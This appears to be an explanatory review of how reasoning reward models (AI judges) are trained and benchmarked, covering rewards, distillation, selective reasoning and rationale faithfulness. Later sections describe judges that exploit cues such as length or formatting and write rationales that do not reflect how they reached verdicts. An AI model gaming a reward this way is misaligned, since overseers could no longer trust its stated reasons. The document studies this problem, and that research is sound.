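The same method can train a judge that sees only one answer. *Libra* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects reasoning models' solutions to maths problems and marks each one right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The judge first learns to imitate correct judgements by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It then decides whether each solution is correct without seeing the known answer, and receives a reward of 1 if it decides correctly, minus a penalty for length.

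Hong and colleagues, by contrast, prefer long rationales. For each training pair, they sample several rationales from a reasoning model and keep the longest one that reaches the right verdict, because long rationales more often include second thoughts and alternative approaches. They concede that this teaches the judge to repeat itself, and they rely on reinforcement learning to reduce the repetition.

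### Rewarding scores

A score carries more information than a choice between two answers, but someone has to decide the right score. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this by training the judge with only pairwise labels. The judge scores the two answers in a pair separately, from 0 to 10, and both outputs receive a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. Scores of 2 and 1 receive the same reward as 10 and 9, so, as with a scalar reward model, the scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

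Think-RM's graded version uses labels that show how much better one answer is than the other. They run from −3 (answer A is much better) to +3 (answer B is much better), with no zero. A judge earns a reward of 1 for the exact grade and 0.5 for any other grade that favors the better answer. If the label is −3, verdicts of −2 and −1 both earn 0.5, even though −2 is closer.

The Meta and Yale study by Liu and colleagues does make this distinction. Its gold judge gives every answer a whole-number score $s$ from 0 to 9, and the judge in training predicts a score $\hat{s}$. The largest possible error is 9, and 9 squared is 81, so the reward for a valid prediction is:

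$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

An invalid output earns −1. If the true score is 7, a prediction of 7 earns 1, a prediction of 5 earns 1 − 4/81 (about 0.95), and a prediction of 2 earns 1 − 25/81 (about 0.69).

GRPO rescales rewards within each group of outputs, so the effect of a 0.05 penalty for being two points out depends on the other outputs in the group. Suppose four outputs predict 7, 7, 6 and 5, and the correct score is 7. Their rewards are 1, 1, 0.988 and 0.951, and their advantages are +0.76, +0.76, +0.15 and −1.68, so training strongly discourages the prediction of 5. Now suppose the outputs are 7, 7, 5 and an unreadable one. The advantages become +0.60, +0.60, +0.54 and −1.73. Training then reinforces the prediction of 5 nearly as much as the correct ones, because the unreadable output's reward is so much lower than the other three. This may be part of the reason why Liu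 and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved their judges' formatting, since the judges had already learned to score by imitation but still produced some malformed outputs.

Squared error also rewards hedging. Suppose a judge estimates that an answer is equally likely to deserve a 3 or a 9. Predicting 6 guarantees a reward of 0.89, even though 6 can't be right under that estimate, while predicting either 3 or 9 earns 0.78 on average. On answers that people disagree about, this pulls scores toward the middle of the scale, where they are more likely to tie.

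### Distilling a stronger judge

In distillation, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. To train a judge this way, the larger model reads the answers without seeing a label and reasons to a verdict, and the smaller model trains on the full text. This text shows how the larger model reached a verdict it did not know in advance, unlike the justifications for RM-R1. The method requires that developers can see the larger model's reasoning, which is partly why Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. It produced about 164,000 training examples and also served as the gold judge.

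The team then compared judges trained with distillation and reinforcement learning to judges trained with reinforcement learning only. They measured agreement with the gold judge on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The 4-billion-parameter judge scored 85.9 with distillation and 85.1 without it. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 89.3 and 86.0. Distillation improved agreement only a little, but policies trained with the two kinds of judge behaved very differently.

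Distillation also took less compute. By the study's figures, two or three passes through the data took 160–240 GPU-hours, while 100–200 steps of reinforcement learning took about 640–1,280. These figures exclude the compute used to run the teacher.

Chen and colleagues found that RM-R1 needed both distillation and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the model's full reasoning ability, while a judge trained only by distillation tended to overfit to patterns in its training examples. In *ReasonGRM*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose the examples more carefully. They selected high-quality rationales for the judge to imitate and saved reinforcement learning for difficult cases.

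### Judges that write their own criteria

Some training methods also specify what the rationale should contain. RM-R1 solves reasoning problems itself and writes weighted criteria for conversation. It must also justify those weights and quote or summarise the passages that support its assessment. A judge that relies on its own solution may reject a correct answer if that solution is wrong.

When a judge scores responses against written criteria, its verdict depends heavily on how it weights them. Suppose one condolence letter deserves 9 for warmth and 5 for practical help, and another deserves 6 and 9. The first letter wins by 7.4 to 7.2 if warmth counts for 60% of the score, but the second wins by 7.8 to 6.6 if warmth counts for 40%. RM-R1's reward depends only on the final verdict, so a judge that picks the right letter and then chooses weights to justify its choice earns the full reward.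 Training therefore improves the criteria only to the extent that better criteria lead to more correct verdicts.

DeepSeek-GRM deals with this uncertainty by sampling many sets of criteria, which it writes itself and can apply to one answer or several at once. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced the model's training method, Self-Principled Critique Tuning. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the training used about 1.27 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 237,000 for reinforcement learning, far more than J1 used.

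When DeepSeek-GRM runs several times on the same answers, it can write different principles each time. The principles might give more weight to warmth in one run and to practical help in another, so a vote across runs averages over plausible weightings as well as errors in reasoning. But some sets of principles will be irrelevant or badly applied, and a simple vote gives those runs the same weight as the good ones. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, the meta reward model, to filter the votes before counting them. On three sets of knowledge and reasoning questions, accuracy with 32 votes was 63.6% without the filter and 65.0% with it. The filter can also make errors, which affect which votes count.

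### Comparing the recipes on one judge

Most of these projects used different models and data, so their training recipes are hard to compare. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested several recipes on the same 4-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy figures measure agreement with a gold judge trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories.

| Recipe | What the judge learned from | Accuracy |
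|---|---|---|
| No training | Nothing | 60.0% |
| Filtered rationales (STaR) | Its own rationales that reached the right verdict | 60.7% |
| Distillation | Reasoning by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 64.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | A check of each verdict against the gold judge's label | 83.2% |

Training a judge on filtered rationales, which uses its successes but not its failures, improves it very little. Mahan and colleagues found the same two years earlier with a different model and dataset, though the two studies share some researchers.

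The low figure for distillation is weak evidence against the method, because the gold judge writes no reasoning and the rationales had to come from a different teacher. Distillation trains a judge to agree with its teacher, and this teacher may have rated stories differently from the gold judge. Distillation worked well in the Meta and Yale study, where the teacher was also the gold judge. Developers should therefore check how good a teacher's verdicts are before training a judge on its reasoning.

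Reinforcement learning also took a while to produce large gains. In a separate run, accuracy rose from 59.7% to only 64.5% after 100 steps. This was about what distillation achieved, so stopping there would have made the two methods look equally good. Accuracy reached 71.5% after 200 steps and 82.3% after 300. With the study's 16 prompts per step and eight rationales per prompt, 300 steps required 38,400 judgements.

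The advantage is much smaller on unfamiliar material. The 23-point gain was on test stories from the same source as the training stories, and the same gold judge labelled both. In *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues trained another 4-billion-parameter Qwen judge on a broad mixture of preference data. GRPO raised its average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 65.9%, and DPO did just as well at 65.8%. Reinforcement learning is clearly good at teaching a judge one particular set of preferences, but the gain on stories is weak evidence of how much better a judge will be in general.

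### Adding human critiques and self-training

Recipes that reward only the verdict have two problems. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound judgement, and the judge learns nothing from a group of outputs that are all right or all wrong. EnGRICH addresses both problems with a small number of human critiques. Its training set has 12,000 pairs with critiques and 48,000 with labels only.

A helper called MetaCritic learns from the human critiques. One part of it reads a new pair of answers and lists the key points that a good critique should make. Another part checks the judge's critique and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With $m$ points matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique's score is:

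$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

For the question about the discounted shirt, the key points might be that the discount applies to the original price, that answer A uses the wrong figure, that answer B's figure is right, and that B shows no working. A critique that makes only the first three points scores 6/7, or 0.86. One that makes two, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57.

A judge with the right verdict receives a reward of $1 + \lambda q$, where $\lambda$ sets how much the critique counts. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the rewards for the two critiques would be 1.43 and 1.29. Because these rewards differ, the judge can now learn from a group in which every verdict is right. A wrong verdict receives 0, however good the critique is. If every verdict in a group is wrong, the judge revises one of its critiques using the key points but not the label. If the revision reaches the right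 verdict, it replaces the failed attempt. MetaCritic is needed only in training.

Li and colleagues report that the Qwen judge averaged 69.2%, compared with 65.9% for GRPO alone. The Gemma judge averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4%, but its gain depended on training MetaCritic alongside the judge. When they stopped updating the part that lists key points, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7%, slightly worse than GRPO with no critiques, so poor key points can evidently do more harm than none. MetaCritic learned from the human critiques only indirectly, through lists of key points that a large commercial model made from them.

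Other researchers try to reduce the need for human input. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) first trains a "preference-proving" model on about 40,500 examples with rationales. This model reads two answers and a preference label and writes an argument for the label, so it can add rationales to large preference sets that have none. It needs relatively little data because it only has to explain a choice. The judge then goes through three rounds of self-training, learning from its own outputs on half a million new unlabelled examples each round.

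This greatly enlarges the supply of training data but makes it less reliable. The proving model is always given the label, so it will argue for a mislabelled answer as readily as for a good one. Self-training has no outside label to expose an error, and a mistake from one round can become training data for the next. *ConsistRM* also uses self-training to avoid the cost of labels, with the consistency of the judge's outputs as its training signal. Like voting, this cannot expose a mistake that the judge makes every time.

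## Whether reasoning makes judges more accurate

Reasoning makes judges clearly more accurate on logic, mathematics and code. On factual recall and ordinary chat, it helps little and sometimes makes them less accurate. The best evidence comes from a few experiments that test the same model with and without a rationale. Most published comparisons are less informative because the reasoning judge and the scalar model differ in base model, training data, or both.

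### What the benchmarks measure

A judging benchmark is a set of prompts, each with two or more answers, one of which is labelled as the best. A judge's score is the share of prompts on which it picks the labelled answer, so guessing between two answers scores 50%.

RewardBench is the most widely used benchmark. Its pairs cover easy chat, difficult chat, safety, and a "reasoning" category of maths and code. The best scores are close to the maximum, but a model can earn some of them from formatting alone. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, note that in the maths pairs the preferred answer often puts its final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A model that favours boxed results will therefore score well on these pairs without checking the maths. RewardBench 2, the 2025 successor, uses new prompts and mostly asks the model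 to pick the best of four answers, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. The controlled tests of reasoning described below still use the original.

RM-Bench penalises judges that reward presentation. One language model writes both answers to a prompt, and the worse answer differs from the better one in a small way, such as containing a wrong fact. Each answer also comes in plainer and more elaborate versions. The better answer is more elaborate in the easy comparisons, the two are equally elaborate in the normal ones, and the worse answer is more elaborate in the hard ones. A judge that favours elaborate answers will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones.

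Each item in JudgeBench pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to a difficult question about knowledge, reasoning, maths or coding. The labels come from known answers rather than people's preferences. The main set has only 350 pairs, so a difference of a few points in one category can amount to a handful of questions. The benchmark's own procedure shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as errors, so a score below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Papers that score each order separately report higher figures.

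RMB covers practical requests, with separate sections for helpfulness and harmlessness. It tests whether a judge can choose between two answers and pick the best of several.

The meaning of a higher score depends on where the labels come from. When maths labels come from known answers, a judge that scores higher is right more often. Chat labels usually record what some annotators or another model preferred, so a higher score may only mean that the judge agrees with them more often.

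### Why a rationale might help

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes a search, but checking the answer "89 and 97" takes one multiplication. Similarly, a judge that cannot set up the equation for the discounted shirt can still confirm that 20% off £50 leaves £40. An answer-only judge cannot write out either calculation before giving its score.

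How much a judge gains from seeing the candidate answers depends on the question. Someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened gains little from seeing "1932" and "1934" side by side. Even when a question can be worked out, recognising the right answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answers in JudgeBench's main set. When it judged those pairs, it scored 50.9% with a simple prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one. Some of the failures were verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, but the model plainly had trouble telling its own right answers from its wrong ones.

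The other argument is that writing out intermediate results gives the judge more computation than it would have if it gave its verdict in a single token. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it may run out of layers if a verdict depends on twenty inferences that each need the one before. The extra computation matters less when the answers show their working, because those steps already supply many of the intermediate results. It matters very little for questions of taste, where no chain of inferences leads to the label.

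If these arguments are right, rationales should help a great deal with logic, maths and code, and much less with factual recall. The arguments don't clearly imply how much rationales should help with chat and fiction.

### The same judge with and without a rationale

Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a verdict either immediately, in one token, or after writing a rationale. It writes the rationale when the software adds the word "tie" to the prompt. Both modes use the same weights and the same 20,000 training pairs. Reasoning raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 77.6% to 84.2%, but the gain varied widely by subject.

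| Subject | Benchmark | Answer-only | Reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | JudgeBench | 58.6 | 77.6 | +19.0 |
| Maths | RM-Bench | 75.7 | 89.4 | +13.7 |
| Coding | JudgeBench | 67.9 | 81.0 | +13.1 |
| Code | RM-Bench | 64.9 | 75.8 | +10.9 |
| Easy chat | RewardBench | 88.1 | 94.4 | +6.3 |
| Maths | JudgeBench | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 |
| Safety | RM-Bench | 93.1 | 94.5 | +1.4 |
| Chat | RM-Bench | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
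| Difficult chat | RewardBench | 84.2 | 85.0 | +0.8 |
| Knowledge | JudgeBench | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |

This is close to what one would expect from the arguments. This model's drop on knowledge questions is too small to mean much, but the 4-billion-parameter version fell further, from 63.6% to 58.0%. A judge that lacks a fact can still write plausible sentences about it, and writing them may lead it away from a correct initial judgment.

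Longer reasoning doesn't improve accuracy much on knowledge questions either. OpenAI's o3-mini has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons, and Wu and colleagues list its JudgeBench scores at each one. Between the low and high settings, its score rose from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning and from 83.3% to 100% on coding. On knowledge, it scored 63.0% at the low setting, 62.3% at medium and 67.5% at high.

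A second experiment found a similar overall gain, but its comparison may overstate the benefit of reasoning. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge that gives a verdict, reflects in writing and then gives a final verdict. Its first verdicts averaged 76.8% accuracy on the same three benchmarks, and its final ones 82.9%. The reinforcement learning rewarded only the reflection and the final verdict, so the first verdict received less training.

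The study also trained a version with ordinary reinforcement learning on its verdicts. Without reflection, that judge scored 83.5% on RM-Bench, compared with 74.8% for CAMEL's first verdicts, and reflection added half a percentage point. Part of the RM-Bench gain that both studies credit to reasoning may therefore come from reinforcement learning, which neither study applied to the answer-only verdicts it used for comparison. The JudgeBench gain seems more likely to come from reasoning, since reflection raised the same judge's score from 62.9% to 74.2%. On RewardBench, reflection lowered its score from 91.2% to 90.0%.

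*Reward Reasoning Model* includes another control, DirectJudge, which has the same base model and training data as the reasoning judge but writes no rationale. With 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge beat it by only 0.8 points on RewardBench overall, 91.2% to 90.4%. That small difference combines a large gain in maths and code, from 90.9% to 98.3%, with a loss on difficult chat, from 85.1% to 81.1%. With 7 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points in maths and code but lowered it by 4.8 points on safety.

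Reasoning shows no consistent effect on chat accuracy. Accuracy on easy chat rose by 6.3 points in one study and fell by 1.4 points with the larger judge in the other. The benchmarks' chat sections also mix pairs that differ by a factual error, an ignored instruction or tone, and a rationale may not affect accuracy equally on all three.

Even when reasoning raises average accuracy, it also makes some correct verdicts wrong. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* corrected 952 of its quick verdicts by reasoning and reversed 331 that had been right. The judge would have scored 92.2% if it had always used the correct verdict when the two differed, compared with 88.2% when it reasoned every time.

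*LitBench* (2025), a benchmark of paired Reddit stories labeled by readers' votes, found that chain of thought can lower a judge's accuracy on creative writing. This may be because readers vote for stories that moved or amused them, while a judge that has to give reasons looks for qualities it can name, such as structure and vivid detail. If those qualities only loosely match what readers enjoyed, reasoning from them can lead the judge to choose a different story than readers did. A judge that gives only an answer can learn which stories readers vote for without having to explain why.

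### Scalar models against reasoning judges

The comparison that proponents cite most often is between separately developed models. Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, introduced a judge called Branch-and-Rethink. It first picks a few of nine possible criteria and notes potential problems, then rereads both answers with those problems in mind. Their results include scalar models and other reasoning judges:

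| Model | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | Scalar | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 |
| InternLM2-reward, 7B | Scalar | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| JudgeLRM, 7B | Reasoning | 75.2 | 64.7 | 53.1 |
| RM-R1 (Qwen), 14B | Reasoning | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 8B | Reasoning | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 |
| Branch-and-Rethink, 14B | Reasoning | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 |

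The 70-billion-parameter scalar model has the best RewardBench score but scores lower than much smaller reasoning judges on RM-Bench, even with the 73.8 that other papers report for it. Jiao and colleagues conclude that scalar models plateau on tasks that need reasoning.

The breakdown by difficulty suggests that much of the gap comes instead from a bias toward elaborate formatting. The 70-billion-parameter model scores 91.8% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, 76.1% on the normal ones and 44.8% on the hard ones. Only the answers' presentation changes between levels, not their content, so this bias explains most of the model's errors and why it does worse than guessing on the hard comparisons.

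A judge can avoid being misled by formatting without writing a rationale. In answer-only mode, Wu and colleagues' judge scored 79.4%, 80.1% and 81.5% on the easy, normal and hard comparisons, so its accuracy did not fall as the formatting became more misleading. Reasoning added 10.1, 7.7 and 5.9 points, helping least on the hard comparisons. The judge reads both answers together, unlike a scalar model, and its training data also differed. Either difference could explain why it resisted misleading formatting without reasoning.

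Better data has also raised scalar scores considerably. Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen base, is the strongest in the comparison by Wu and colleagues:

| 8-billion-parameter model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Wu and colleagues' judge, answer-only | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
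| Wu and colleagues' judge, reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |

The scalar model scores higher than the reasoning judge on two of the three benchmarks, but its average is one point lower. Wu and colleagues report that it was trained on 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many examples as their own judge. On this evidence, reasoning mainly reduces the amount of preference data needed. The ratio overstates this saving, because the Qwen base model had already learned to reason from a great deal of other training, and the reasoning judge makes more use of that training than the scalar model does.

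No type of model leads on every benchmark. Among the models in these comparisons, a scalar model has the highest RewardBench score (95.1), and a specialist reasoning judge has the highest RM-Bench score (88.2). The highest JudgeBench score (86.2) is from o3-mini at its high setting, a general reasoning model that OpenAI did not build as a judge. The 14-billion-parameter Branch-and-Rethink judge has the highest RMB score (74.7).

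Small reasoning judges often score poorly in benchmark tables, but the earlier ones were probably held back more by weaker base models and training than by their size. JudgeLRM, with 7 billion parameters, trails a scalar model of the same size on all three of Jiao and colleagues' benchmarks, and they infer that reasoning gives clear gains only beyond 14 billion parameters. That is hard to reconcile with the result for their own 8-billion-parameter judge, which has a higher average score than every larger rival in their table. The controlled evidence doesn't support a threshold either. In Wu and colleagues' study, reasoning raised the average of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 76.9% to 81.5%.

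### What a written score leaves out

A rationale can contain more useful information than the verdict that follows it. Lee and colleagues, who found that a numerical head ranked answers better than written scores did on familiar data, also tested their models on two benchmarks from outside the training sources, RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. For each prompt, PPE Correctness has several answers from one model, each labeled correct or incorrect. All the models below started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and were trained on the same data.

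| Source of the score | RM-Bench | PPE maths | PPE science | PPE code | PPE instructions | PPE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model, no rationale | 75.7 | 76.1 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 64.1 | 65.8 |
| Score written after a rationale | 81.3 | 85.6 | 59.1 | 50.0 | 52.3 | 64.0 |
| Head reading a rationale (LatentRM) | 82.8 | 92.7 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 72.1 |

The scalar model beat written scores on familiar data, but here it scores 5.6 points below them on RM-Bench and only slightly above them on PPE. The head that reads a rationale has the best average on both. Training the rationales specifically to help the head, as LatentRM does, is not the main reason for its lead. A simpler version, which trained its rationales for the accuracy of their written scores, still reached 71.9% on PPE once a head read them. The head therefore recovers information that the written score loses. Lee and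 colleagues also found that LatentRM's head often ranked answers correctly when the scores written in the rationale ranked them wrongly.

It isn't clear why the written score does so much worse. Ties may be part of the reason, since two answers can easily both get 8.0. The judge may also mention an error but deduct too little for it, whereas a trained head can learn how much each kind of remark should count.

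Contrary to the usual pattern, the scalar model beat every version that reasoned when the task was instruction-following, where a correct answer obeys rules such as a word limit. Checking an answer is easier than producing one only if the judge can do the check. Software can check many of these rules in a fraction of a second, but language models are unreliable at counting words, and a miscount in a rationale looks as authoritative as a correct count.

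These results come from one training run per model. The scalar model scored each answer alone, while the others received all the answers together, so the gap between the first row and the other two may partly reflect the effect of seeing the answers side by side. This difference does not affect the gap between written scores and the head.

### Longer rationales and more votes

Developers can make a reasoning judge more accurate, up to a point, by using more computation, either to let it reason for longer or to take a vote over several rationales.

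Voting helps weak judges more than strong ones. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, voting over 16 rationales instead of using one raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's RewardBench accuracy by 2.6 points, from 82.2% to 84.8%, and the larger judge's by 0.7 points, from 91.2% to 91.9%.

Voting can help more when a judge must pick the best of many answers, because one wrong verdict can eliminate the right answer. The same study ran knockout tournaments among 32 candidate answers to questions from three sets, two on general and scientific knowledge and one on maths. The larger judge's final choice was correct 77.4% of the time with one verdict per match and 79.7% with five. A tournament of 32 answers has 31 matches, so the gain of 2.3 percentage points took 155 verdicts instead of 31.

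More rounds of reasoning can make a judge worse. Jiao and colleagues trained versions of their 14-billion-parameter judge with one, two, three and four rounds. On all three benchmarks, accuracy was highest with two rounds and fell with each additional one. They speculate that a judge told to recheck its work repeatedly starts to find errors that aren't there. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' results, in which the judge reversed some verdicts it had initially got right.

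Even with only two rounds of reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter Branch-and-Rethink judge took 15.9 seconds per comparison on a pair of Nvidia H100 processors, about 64 times as long as the 70-billion-parameter scalar model, which took 0.25 seconds. The judge's average accuracy was 5.4 points higher. Jiao and colleagues argue that a training system can hide much of the delay by scoring some answers while it works on others, but the developer still has to pay for the processors.

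### Reasoning only when the judge is unsure

If a rationale changes only some verdicts, a developer can save money by asking for one only where it is likely to matter. Three methods from 2026 try this, all using the model's own uncertainty to decide when to ask.

CAMEL reads the probabilities behind its first verdict and computes a confidence score:

$$c = \left| \log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \right|$$

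If $c$ is at least 5, the judge stops after its first verdict. Otherwise it reflects and gives a second verdict. At $c = 5$, the judge assigns one verdict about 148 times ($e^5$) the probability of the other, or roughly 99.3% against 0.7%.

With this rule, average accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 76.8% for first verdicts alone and 82.9%, the study's headline figure, for reflecting every time. Selective reflection therefore kept about 70% of the gain from always reflecting while saving computation. Zhu and colleagues report that the selective version still beat two 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judges with far fewer tokens. One of those judges wrote about 900 tokens per comparison on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

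*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* lost no accuracy on average but saved less. Its first test checks whether the difference between the two probabilities, $|P(A) - P(B)|$, is above a threshold of 0.642. If the model gives A 0.90 and B 0.08, the difference is 0.82, and the judge stops without reasoning. If it gives them 0.60 and 0.38, the difference is only 0.22, and the judge reasons if a second test also indicates uncertainty. The second test measures how much probability the model gives to words other than "A" and "B", which increases when the model is not ready to choose.

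This saved an average of 22.5% of the tokens across three benchmarks, with an average accuracy of 84.3%, compared with 84.2% for reasoning every time. The judge saved 39.1% of its tokens on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, where its confidence was rarely high enough for it to stop.

The second test may not be worth using. With only the difference between the two probabilities, the judge saved 57.7%, 36.5% and 28.8% of its tokens on the three benchmarks, an average of 41%. Its accuracy averaged 84.1%. Most developers would probably accept this loss of about 0.2 points to save nearly twice as many tokens as with both tests.

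Confidence was a good but imperfect guide to correctness. The judge with both tests stopped early on 5,687 of 14,632 comparisons and was wrong on 214 of those. Writing a rationale would have corrected only 64 of these errors, and the judge would have reached the same wrong verdict on the other 150.

In *Reason Only When Needed*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure a model's uncertainty by having it answer each question quickly five times. If at least four answers agree, the model returns that answer without further reasoning. On a set of maths problems, 58% needed no long rationale. They say this cut waiting time by 62% and computation by 49%, but their table shows smaller savings. Time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds (35%), and computation fell from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations (33%). They appear to have got 49% by dividing the difference in computation by 15.7 instead of 23.4.

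Accuracy on those problems rose from 75.2% to 78.4% when the model skipped unnecessary reasoning, which is further evidence that reasoning can make a model less accurate on easy cases. But the test seems to measure how well the model solves problems, not how well it judges other models' answers. On judging benchmarks, Xue and colleagues report that their 32-billion-parameter judge scored 91.5% on RewardBench and 79.2% on RM-Bench. The RM-R1 judge of the same size, which always reasons, scored 91.4% and 79.1%.

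Token savings could be smaller in policy training than on RewardBench. Many RewardBench pairs have an obvious winner, while a policy's answers to a single prompt all come from the same model and are often close in quality. RM-Bench and JudgeBench also pair answers from the same model that are often close in quality, and the more cautious rule in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* saved only 22.3% of the tokens on RM-Bench and 6.2% on JudgeBench.

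## Whether the written reasons explain the verdict

Accuracy figures measure only whether verdicts are correct, so the claim that rationales show why a judge reached its verdict needs separate evidence. That evidence has to distinguish three easily confused properties: whether the verdict is right, whether the rationale is true of the answers, and whether the verdict depends on the rationale, so that a different rationale would have led to a different verdict.

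Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. In the question about the discounted shirt, answer A shows its working and wrongly gives £48, while answer B correctly gives £50 with no working. Three invented judgements show the possible failures:

| What fails | Rationale | Verdict | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict is right | "Answer A shows its working and answer B shows none." | A | The remark is true and decided the verdict, but B is correct. |
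| The rationale is true | "Answer A subtracts £8 from £40 and gets £32, which is below the sale price." | B | Answer A adds £8 and gets £48. The judge chose correctly because it misread A. |
| The verdict depends on the rationale | "£40 is 80% of the original price, so the original price was £50, as B states." | B | The judge prefers short answers and would have chosen B whatever it wrote. |

Researchers need only a known correct answer to test a judge's verdict, and a careful reader can check the rationale against the answers being judged. Testing whether the verdict depends on the rationale takes an experiment. Most research on judges' rationales concerns their quality, and very little tests this dependence.

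### Why rewarding the verdict permits bad rationales

A guess between two answers is right half the time, and if the reward depends only on the verdict, a correct guess gets the same reward as a sound judgement. Suppose a judge writes eight rationales for one pair. In two of them, it checks the answers properly and reaches the right verdict. In the other six it guesses, and three of the guesses are right. All five right verdicts get an advantage of +0.77, and the three wrong ones get −1.29.

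Although a guess can be lucky, the six guesses in this group have an average advantage of −0.26, so training still favours checking over blind guessing. But the incentive to check disappears if a simple cue, such as length, picks the labelled answer as often as checking does. The judge can then write "Answer B is more detailed" without checking and lose no reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often right verdicts come with flawed critiques. They used HelpSteer3, a set of answer pairs with human preferences and written critiques, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare each judge's main criticisms with the human ones. The critique was flawed in 26.1% of right verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% from a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge. In one flawed critique, a judge called two accounts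 of the French Revolution factually correct and chose the first for its structure, although the human reviewer had objected to historical errors in the second. On maths problems, by contrast, models rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

"Flawed" here means too unlike the human critique, so the figures probably include some sound observations that the reviewers didn't make. The comparison agreed with hand-made labels on 91.8% of a small sample of 49 critiques. When the researchers instead asked Gemini whether each critique was correct, agreement fell to 73.5%. With GPT-4o mini it was only 26.5%, far worse than a coin toss. An off-the-shelf model can evidently check critiques poorly when it has no human critique to compare them with.

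### Comparing a judge's reasons with people's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a finer measure. GPT-5 split the human critiques of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate points, between three and seven per pair, and dropped vague remarks. Each of 19 models then listed five reasons, in order of importance, before giving its verdict. Another language model matched these reasons to the human points and gave each match a credit between 0 and 1. A reason could match only one point, so a single broad remark could not earn credit for several. The resulting score, *rationale consistency*, is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers:

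$$RC = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $S_k$ is the total credit on pair $k$, and $H_k$ is the number of human points for that pair.

One prompt asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a "count limit" of 100. Reviewers preferred the second of two sets. They noted that the first omitted the product's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 also chose the second set and recovered three of these four points, scoring 75%. The smaller o3-mini made the same choice but recovered none of them, scoring 0%. Its reasons were that the second set carried the label "Under 100 Characters", used emoji and separated the options clearly.

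Those remarks are largely true, but o3-mini relied on the length stated in the answer instead of counting. Rationale consistency therefore measures whether a judge's reasons include what mattered to the reviewers. This standard is sometimes stricter than truth and sometimes looser. A judge gets no credit for finding a real error that the reviewers missed.

Over the whole test, o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash also matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored well below it on rationale consistency. The paper calls this pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. These results suggest only that a judge can often find the preferred answer by an easier method, not that it is pretending.

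The best models scored only about 40%. Judging that score requires knowing how well a second group of reviewers would do on the same test, so the differences between models are more informative. These differences also seem robust, since a different matching model gave nearly identical scores, and the models ranked in much the same order on 207 creative-writing pairs with other annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85).

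### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

The same team then trained judges with a reward for both. A wrong verdict earns 0. A right one earns a score for its list of reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match human points come early:

$$r = \frac{1}{H} \sum_k P_k m_k$$

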